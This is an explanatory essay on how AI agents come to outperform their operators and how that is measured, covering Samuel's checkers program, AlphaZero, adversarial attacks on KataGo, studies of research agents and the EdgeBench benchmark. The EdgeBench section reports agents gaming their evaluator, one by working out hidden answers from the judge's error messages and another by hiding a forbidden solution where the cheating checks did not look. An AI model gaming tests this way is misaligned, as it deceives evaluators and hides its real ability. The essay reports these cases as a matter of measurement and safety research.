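# AI agents that learn quickly and surpass their human operators: how this is measured and what limits it

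## Where the claim comes from, and how agents learn

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using the results of its actions to choose what to do next. Its operator is the person who sets the task, oversees the work and is responsible for it. An agent can learn to do a task better than its operator, sometimes after only hours of practice, and researchers have known this for about as long as machine learning has existed. In July 1959 Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. This is the first well-documented case, and Samuel described the program in enough detail to show where its skill came from.

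### Samuel's checkers program

Checkers suited Samuel because its rules are simple and nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. Exploring every path through a game would have meant considering perhaps 10^40 choices of move, so the program looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves, on the assumption that the machine would always choose the move with the highest score and the opponent the one with the lowest. The estimate was a weighted sum:

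score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, expressed as a difference between the two sides, and each w is that feature's weight.

Samuel gave the program the rules and a fixed value for being ahead in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. He did not let the learning process change this term, noting that if its sign were reversed, the program would only learn to play better and better give-away checkers. He also gave the program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every line of play leads to a win, and nothing in the scoring favored the shortest. Samuel therefore took a little off each score for every move of look-ahead between the scored position and the current one, which made the program choose quick wins and slow losses. He supplied a list of 38 features that he thought might be relevant to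 good play, but did not specify how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad to have. He also chose not to include standard openings.

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games, each with the score its look-ahead search had produced. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a position whose stored score already reflected three further moves, the result was equivalent to a six-move search. The program then stored that score too. It eventually discarded positions it seldom used. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice". A good middle game would have needed at least 20 times as many positions and an excessive amount of machine time, though he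 added in a footnote that this was probably less time than a checkers master takes to become one.

The other method, which he called generalization, stored no positions and adjusted the weights. Two versions of the program played each other. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Nobody told Alpha whether a position was good, so Samuel used the look-ahead as the teacher. After each move the program computed

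δ = (score of the current position after looking ahead) − (score it gave the position one move earlier)

A positive δ suggested that the earlier estimate had been too low and that the features that had raised it deserved more weight, while a negative δ suggested the reverse. The program used 16 features at a time and kept 22 in reserve. A feature whose connection with δ was repeatedly weak went to the back of the reserve queue. When Alpha won, the program copied its weights to Beta. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because Alpha was probably stuck and needed a large change.

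Over the first seven games the program played extremely poorly. By games 15 to 21 some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. One fault was that the program credited spectacular moves instead of the quiet moves that had prepared them. After several repairs, a second series ran much more steadily, with 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws for Alpha in 28 games. By about game 13 or 14, the learning process had revealed that many features had started with the wrong sign. The program still had odd gaps after 28 games, such as being unable to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

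Samuel's checkers program could beat him, but it was not a strong player. Its fame rests on one game in 1962, which it won against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM's newsletter described as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he did not play in the premier events. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an analysis of the game made some thirty years later by Jonathan Schaeffer, using Chinook, the much stronger checkers program he built. Chinook evaluated the game as a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a terrible blunder, and Nealey missed the chance to draw. Samuel's notes had praised that blunder as a masterstroke, and Nealey thought the machine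 had played a perfect ending.

Nealey won the six-game rematch, played by post over more than five months, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. The 1959 claim therefore holds only for the comparison Samuel made, between the program and himself. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, reported that by then the program beat him consistently.

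### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew a much broader conclusion from the checkers machines. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and against the reassuring inference that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction.

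His argument turns on time. Wiener granted that people may be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But the understanding can take longer than the machine needs to finish its work, and then human criticism arrives after it has stopped being relevant. On this view a machine can slip out of a person's control without being more intelligent than that person. It only has to be faster. The checkers programs already showed originality, he thought, in unforeseen tactics and even in the way they weighted their strategy. (He put their training at 10 to 20 hours, a longer figure than Samuel's.)

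Control requires information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He pointed to the clumsy endgames of game-playing programs, and expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain did better than machines, though that level might keep rising.

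Samuel replied in *Science*, the same journal, in September 1960. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he restated the belief Wiener had attacked, that a machine has no will and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He gave Fortune the same view four years later. By Burck's account, the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. People would remain superior to machines, because a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how to proceed, which required still greater understanding.

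The two men were largely arguing about different things. Samuel's reply concerns where a machine's goals come from. Wiener's worry about timing does not require the machine to have its own goals, and Samuel's explanation of his defeats, which contrasts seconds with years, comes close to conceding Wiener's premise. The 1959 paper also fits poorly with the slogan. Samuel had put in a procedure for finding weights, and the program used it to correct many weights that had started with the wrong sign. Whether the corrected weights count as something "put in" is mostly a question about words. Samuel could, however, read his program, which Wiener gave him little credit for. It frequently printed its 12 leading features with the figures behind their weights, so there was little delay before Samuel could know what it had learned.

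Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", though he acknowledged that computers had taken over, or soon would take over, many tasks that people once thought only they could do.

### How present agents learn

The checkers program was readable because of how Samuel designed it. In 1959 he distinguished two approaches to machine learning. The first, which led to present agents, was to have a large, randomly connected network learn behaviour through reward and punishment. The second was to have a person design a structure to learn certain specific things. Samuel chose the second because networks of a useful size were far out of reach.

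Such an agent is usually built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Unlike Samuel's 16 weights, these have no individual meanings that anyone chose. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. The software gives the model the operator's task and a list of available tools, such as ones for running code, opening a file or searching the web. When the model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the budget runs out. Much of what the model writes is reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

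The weights get their first useful values in pretraining, on an enormous quantity of mostly human text. For a text of tokens x₁ … x_T, pretraining reduces the quantity

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights together. L is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. The training software works out which way to nudge each weight to make L smaller, nudges them all slightly, and moves on to more text. Predicting the next line of a proof or a repair manual takes some of the knowledge that went into writing it, which is why this simple exercise yields broad abilities. But it rewards resemblance to what people wrote, and whether that caps a model at human skill is a question for a later section.

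Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The model attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and the training makes the better ones more likely. In a simple version the weights move in the direction

(r − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)

where x is the task, y the attempt, r its score and b the average score over the attempts. An attempt that scores above the average becomes more probable and one below it less so. Nobody needs to know how to do the task well, provided that somebody or something can tell which attempt was better.

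The training signal, which tells a learner how well it did, can come from people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions then serve as scores, in far greater numbers than the raters could produce. For some tasks, the signal can come from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of software or the known answer to a mathematical problem. A procedure that decides whether an answer is right without producing the answer is called a verifier. The rules of checkers served as one for Alpha and Beta by determining who had won, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess and Go from self-play alone. Samuel's problem of assigning credit remains, because when an agent takes hundreds of steps and receives one score at the end, the score does not show which steps earned it.

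An agent can also learn within a run, improving during a single task while its weights stay the same. Suppose an operator asks it to make a slow program run faster. The agent times the program, tries a change, times it again, drops what failed, and writes itself a note. After an hour, it may have learned things about the program that were not in its training and that its operator does not know. This knowledge is stored in the text the model is reading (its context) or in files it has saved, and is lost if nobody keeps them. Samuel's rote learner is a fairly close precedent, since its stored positions improved its play while its scoring formula stayed the same.

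Reinforcement learning and learning within a run matter most for an agent that improves while its operator watches, because pretraining ends before the operator sets any task. Reinforcement learning can train the agent on that exact task, and whoever runs the training may see the agent's score start below their own and rise past it. People who use a finished model generally work with fixed weights, so they see it learn only within a run. That learning produces written notes and reasoning, which the operator can try to read if there is time. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, so the operator has to infer what the agent has learned from its behaviour.

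## What it means to exceed an operator

An agent that outscores its operator has exceeded the operator in one comparison, defined by a task, a scoring rule, a human reference group, a budget and a required reliability. Without all five, a claim that the agent is better has no clear meaning. For example, Samuel's checkers program played better than Samuel but worse than the championship contenders, so whether it played "better than people" depends on which people are meant.

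### The five parts of a comparison

Some notation makes the definition exact. Fix the task and the scoring rule, and let q_r(X, B) be the highest score that X reaches or beats in at least a fraction r of attempts on budget B, which covers time, money and tools. The agent exceeds its operator if

q_r(agent, B) > q_r(operator, B)

Changing any of the five parts can change whether an agent counts as exceeding its operator. The simplest example is reliability, r. Suppose an agent scores 90 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while its operator always scores 70. The agent leads 90 to 70 at r = 0.5, which compares typical runs, but trails 0 to 70 at r = 0.95. The agent is therefore the better choice when a bad run can be discarded, but probably not when every run has to be used.

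The scoring rule can determine whether the agent or the operator comes out ahead. For example, on four tests of how much of a fault a repair removes, the operator's repair might remove 50% on three tests and nothing on the fourth, while the agent's removes 30% on all four. The arithmetic mean puts the operator ahead, by 37.5% to 30%. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four results multiplied together) puts the agent ahead, by 30% to 0, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether a repair that fails one test completely is any use.

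Whether an agent exceeds its operator also depends on how many attempts and which tools each is allowed. If an agent solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts and its operator in 80%, the operator is well ahead when each gets one attempt. But with ten attempts and a verifier to pick out a correct answer, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects published human and AI scores, lists diagnosing cases from the New England Journal of Medicine among the tasks where AI has passed an expert baseline. The physicians in that comparison were generalists who worked without search. Specialists with a medical library might have done better.

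Small changes in the task can have the same effect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar.

The reference group causes the most confusion, because "expert" covers a wide range. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected human scores on many of the standard tests, or benchmarks, used for AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one group of PhD-level experts scored 81% in their own fields and another group scored 70%. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%. A model that scored 75% would therefore be above or below "expert level" depending on which group of experts it was compared with.

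An operator is one person, and often not the best available, so exceeding them is a much weaker result than exceeding the best human or a team. The Lab estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched an individual expert and OpenAI's GPT-5 did somewhat better, but GPT-5 was still below a committee of experts and far below the top human performers. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. If an operator and an agent together do better than the agent alone, the operator is still contributing, even if the agent outperforms the operator when each works alone.

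An agent can also match its operator's quality in a tenth of the time or for a tenth of the price. It is then faster or cheaper, but not better. Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can criticize them still applies to an agent that is only faster. Score-expenditure curves distinguish these advantages by plotting the score reached against the money or time spent.

Published claims have often ignored such details. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language models had surpassed people on tests of language understanding. It found faults in the test data, the measures and the human baselines, and concluded that there was no real evidence that either models or people were better. Models have improved enormously since then, but comparisons with people are still unreliable if the human baseline was measured badly.

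### Go programs with a blind spot

None of this seems to matter in Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory and capture stones by surrounding them. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one, and later programs are far stronger. KataGo, the best publicly available program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

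Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but here KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned from its own moves in their games. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

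The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still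 lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have repeated the attack against several leading programs.

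David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the result. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points at each layer, so Wu thinks it learned to count liberties by adding them up along a chain of stones. If the chain forms a ring, this method can count the same liberties repeatedly. Large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a better method would have improved the network's results in training very little. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

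Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested part of this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that is not restricted to passing information between neighbours. It lost to the ring too. The researchers now suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent without the same blind spots. Wu's point about rare positions fits that suspicion well.

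They also tested two ways to train the weakness out. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version, nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. Both approaches worked well against the attacks used in training but failed against new ones, as the table shows. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

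| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
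| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender had 4,096. However, training that attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's compute, and a human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks by hand.

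The essay's author thought that Go programs are not superhuman after all, since strong human players could now beat the strongest programs. One commenter objected that these people were only using a strategy that a computer had found through a lot of computation. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that a match score does not reflect where the players' knowledge came from.

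Most of this disagreement disappears once the comparison specifies whether it concerns average-case or worst-case performance. KataGo's average-case performance is its mean chance of winning against the opponents it usually meets, which is close to 1 when they are people who have never heard of the ring attack. Its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of winning against any possible opponent. At 4,096 visits this was at most about 0.03, because KataGo won only about that often against the adversary. KataGo is therefore superhuman by the first measure and worse than an amateur by the second. Operators can mostly rely on the average, as Go players did for years without finding the weakness, unless someone is trying to make the agent fail.

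### Two studies of agents doing research

Unlike Go, research has no fixed rules or clear winner. Two studies from 2026 tested the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on research and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to retrain small language models to reduce unwanted behaviours. The ten behaviours included deception, agreeing with whatever a user believes, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour on one GPU, received the scores, and posted the results for the others to read. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used data from the tests.

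Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. A method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

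Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from their scores. That difference matters a great deal when the overall score is a geometric mean, since an idea that leaves even one test unimproved scores zero and only someone who can run the tests will find out. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage.

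The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the truth on average. With about four ideas per behaviour, as on the human side, it would be only about one standard deviation above. Luck does not explain everything, because the agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a separate, unseen test for all ten behaviours. But nobody knows how 28 researchers would have done with 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

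The agents' cost advantage is much clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding GPUs, and one researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200. The study shows that agents can search through methods more cheaply than people, but not whether they have better ideas.

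It also tests people and agents together. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores, which suggests the agents needed little of this kind of guidance, though all had read a survey of the human literature before they began.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human graders instead of an automatic score. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked people who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer as conference reviewers. They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave the agent six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and web access for each.

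The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

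But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Their own AI reviewer criticised the draft in every round, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. The choice of scoring rule mattered here too, because one of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

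Two papers are a very small sample, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. The researchers had spent months on their questions while the agents had six days, so the study does not show how a researcher would have done in six days. Still, both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so it is doubtful that a larger budget would have helped.

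The two studies are reasonably consistent. Chen and colleagues had already decided what counted as success, and a computer could measure it in minutes. In the other study, the agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would settle a question and when an answer was good enough, and they did this badly.

### Whether ability fits on one scale

People who call an agent "smarter" than its operator usually mean more than a win in one comparison. If ability were a single quantity, one number for each side would determine the result of every comparison. There is good evidence that ability is something like a single quantity among AI models.

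Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that have taken them. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject areas. Researchers often summarise such data with a factor model:

score of model i on benchmark b ≈ m_b + λ_b g_i + error

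Here g_i is the general ability of model i, m_b is a baseline for benchmark b, and λ_b measures how strongly results on that benchmark depend on general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found that one factor explained 66% of the variation across 591 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

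Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that such models differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Scores on particular skills can also be nearly uncorrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models, yet the correlation between a test of coding and a test of hard general knowledge is only 0.04. Equal steps on a capability index also need not be equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

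More basically, these correlations compare models with other models. They suggest that a model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at coding too, but they do not show that a model that beats its operator at mathematics will beat the operator at anything else.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested this by adding groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the groups ranked in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, individual experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. To get this result, the Lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for models, so the method rated their ability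 as exceptional.

Missing data explains part of this, since most of the human groups had only two to four scores. When the Lab filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The Lab's explanation is that what is difficult for people differs from what is difficult for models. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where objects are in a room, but a model that can solve the same problem may not be able to.

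Go provides an even clearer counterexample. In the Elo system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so the adversary's results against KataGo would place it far above every human player, yet it loses to amateurs. No single rating scale can correctly rank the adversary, KataGo and an amateur, because each of them beats one of the others.

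A single scale is useful for summarizing how fast models are improving, but it is a poor guide for an operator, who needs to know about the particular tasks in their own work. Success on one task may be weak evidence of success on the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes models whose weak spots are local and hard to foresee, and small changes in the wording of a request can expose them.

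### An argument in three premises

The prediction that an agent will exceed its operator therefore needs a separate argument for each task. In outline, it goes like this:

- **Premise 1:** The operator's skill does not limit the training signal.
- **Premise 2:** The task leaves room above the operator's level.
- **Premise 3:** Enough experience and computing are affordable.
- **Conclusion:** The agent will exceed its operator on that task.

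Premise 1 is easiest to defend when the signal comes from a verifier, such as the rules of a game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising results, argues that learning from reward can produce strategies with no human precedent, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom. The premise is much less secure when the signal is somebody's judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that research by agents could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Training on judgements that miss these errors would reward agents for making them.

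Premise 2 depends on the task ceiling, which is the highest possible score on a task. If an operator never loses at noughts and crosses, an agent cannot do better against a competent opponent. In contrast, nobody knows how high the ceiling is for tasks such as persuasion.

Premise 3 assumes the conclusion if "enough" means whatever amount turns out to be sufficient. "Enough" has to refer to an amount that someone can estimate beforehand, in games, experiments or dollars, and would be willing to fund. Chen and colleagues could run about 150 attempts per behaviour because each took half an hour on one GPU, and they expect slower progress on failures that only appear after days of work.

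An agent may still surpass the operator who taught it when a premise fails, for instance by making fewer careless mistakes. The premises must also be about the same comparison as the conclusion. KataGo appears to satisfy all three premises: the rules decide who wins, it is possible to play much better than humans do, and its developers had the resources to train it. It became superhuman against ordinary opponents. But large rings were so rare in its games that it learned almost nothing about them, even with an accurate training signal, and it could still lose to Pelrine.

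## How fast agents learn

Whether an agent can get enough experience to pass its operator depends on how fast it learns, which people measure in three ways. Speed per hour is the skill gained in a stretch of ordinary time. Speed per example, usually called sample efficiency, is the skill gained from each game, experiment or action. Speed per unit of computing is the skill gained from a given amount of processor time, and so roughly from a given amount of money. A simple identity connects them:

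hours needed = (examples needed × computing per example) / computing available per hour

If the machines can work in parallel, doubling their number halves the training time. The agent still needs the same number of examples and the same total amount of computing. An agent can therefore learn in much less time than a person even though it needs many more examples.

### Go and chess programs that taught themselves

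The clearest case of fast learning comes from DeepMind's game programs of 2017 and 2018. The earlier AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, had started by imitating human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which received only the rules and began by playing at random.

Like KataGo, AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. The search then tests the network's suggestions by exploring continuations, 1,600 of them for each move during training. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that it has seldom tried, or that have led to good positions so far. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually point to much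 stronger moves than p does. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The term (z − v)² pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The sum pulls its first impression of each move towards what the search concluded, and the last term keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets. Samuel's checkers program also learned from its own look-ahead, but Samuel had to supply the features. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, though as KataGo's trouble with rings suggests, that opponent has the same blind spots.

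After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for about 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

The 4.9 million games fit into three days because many were played at once. Each move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasted about 200 moves, playing all the games one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so roughly 1,500 must have been in progress at any time.

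Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after two.

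Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single TPU, which was about as fast as a high-end graphics card, would have needed more than two years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports 44 million games of chess over the full nine hours of training. At a steady pace, AlphaZero would have played nearly 20 million games by the time it passed Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero took nine times as long to pass its own rival but needed only about 2.5 million games, though this comparison is loose because Go and chess are different games.

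The two versions of the AlphaZero paper allow a closer comparison, because both report when AlphaZero surpassed the same earlier Go program. This took 8 hours and 165,000 training steps in the 2017 version, and 30 hours and 74,000 steps in the 2018 version. (A step is one update of the weights, using 4,096 positions.) The later run took almost four times as long but used less than half as many steps.

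Nobody keeps a full count of the games a grandmaster plays, but ten a day for 30 years comes to about 110,000. AlphaZero had played about 20 million, around 180 times as many, when it passed Stockfish. It would have needed fewer to match a grandmaster, since Stockfish is much stronger than any person, but probably still far more than the grandmaster played.

This comparison is slightly biased against the machine. A grandmaster learns from books, coaches and other people's games, and starts with years of experience with rules, plans and opponents. Silver and colleagues point out that human knowledge of Go comes from millions of games played over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover that knowledge, and did so in an unusual order. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in its training. A learner's measured sample efficiency therefore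 depends on when we start counting its experience, and counts for people usually leave out what earlier players discovered.

Efficiency in learning is also separate from efficiency in use. Once trained, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time, because millions of practice games had trained its network to pick out the few positions worth examining.

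### Learning curves over twelve hours

AlphaZero learned by changing its weights. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) instead measured learning within a run, over about 38,000 hours of agents' work. ByteDance Seed is the AI research group of the Chinese technology company ByteDance.

EdgeBench has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57 hours per task. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and some ran for up to 72 hours.

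The agent works in a closed workspace with the task materials and any tests it can run itself. It submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent must then wait before submitting again. The benchmark also scores the workspace at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so researchers can see progress between submissions. The curves show the best score so far, so they never fall.

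The judge has to be separate because agents learn about the judge as well as the task. While ByteDance Seed was developing the benchmark, one agent had to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder. It made more than 400 submissions, worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported, and submitted a table of them, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best attempt that used physics scored 0.165. Another agent put a forbidden solution in a folder that the checks for cheating skipped, and solved 82 of 84 hidden cases. On a learning curve, tricks like these would look like extremely fast learning. The team revised or removed the affected tasks and left these runs out of the results, but acknowledges that its safeguards cannot stop every such trick.

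| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
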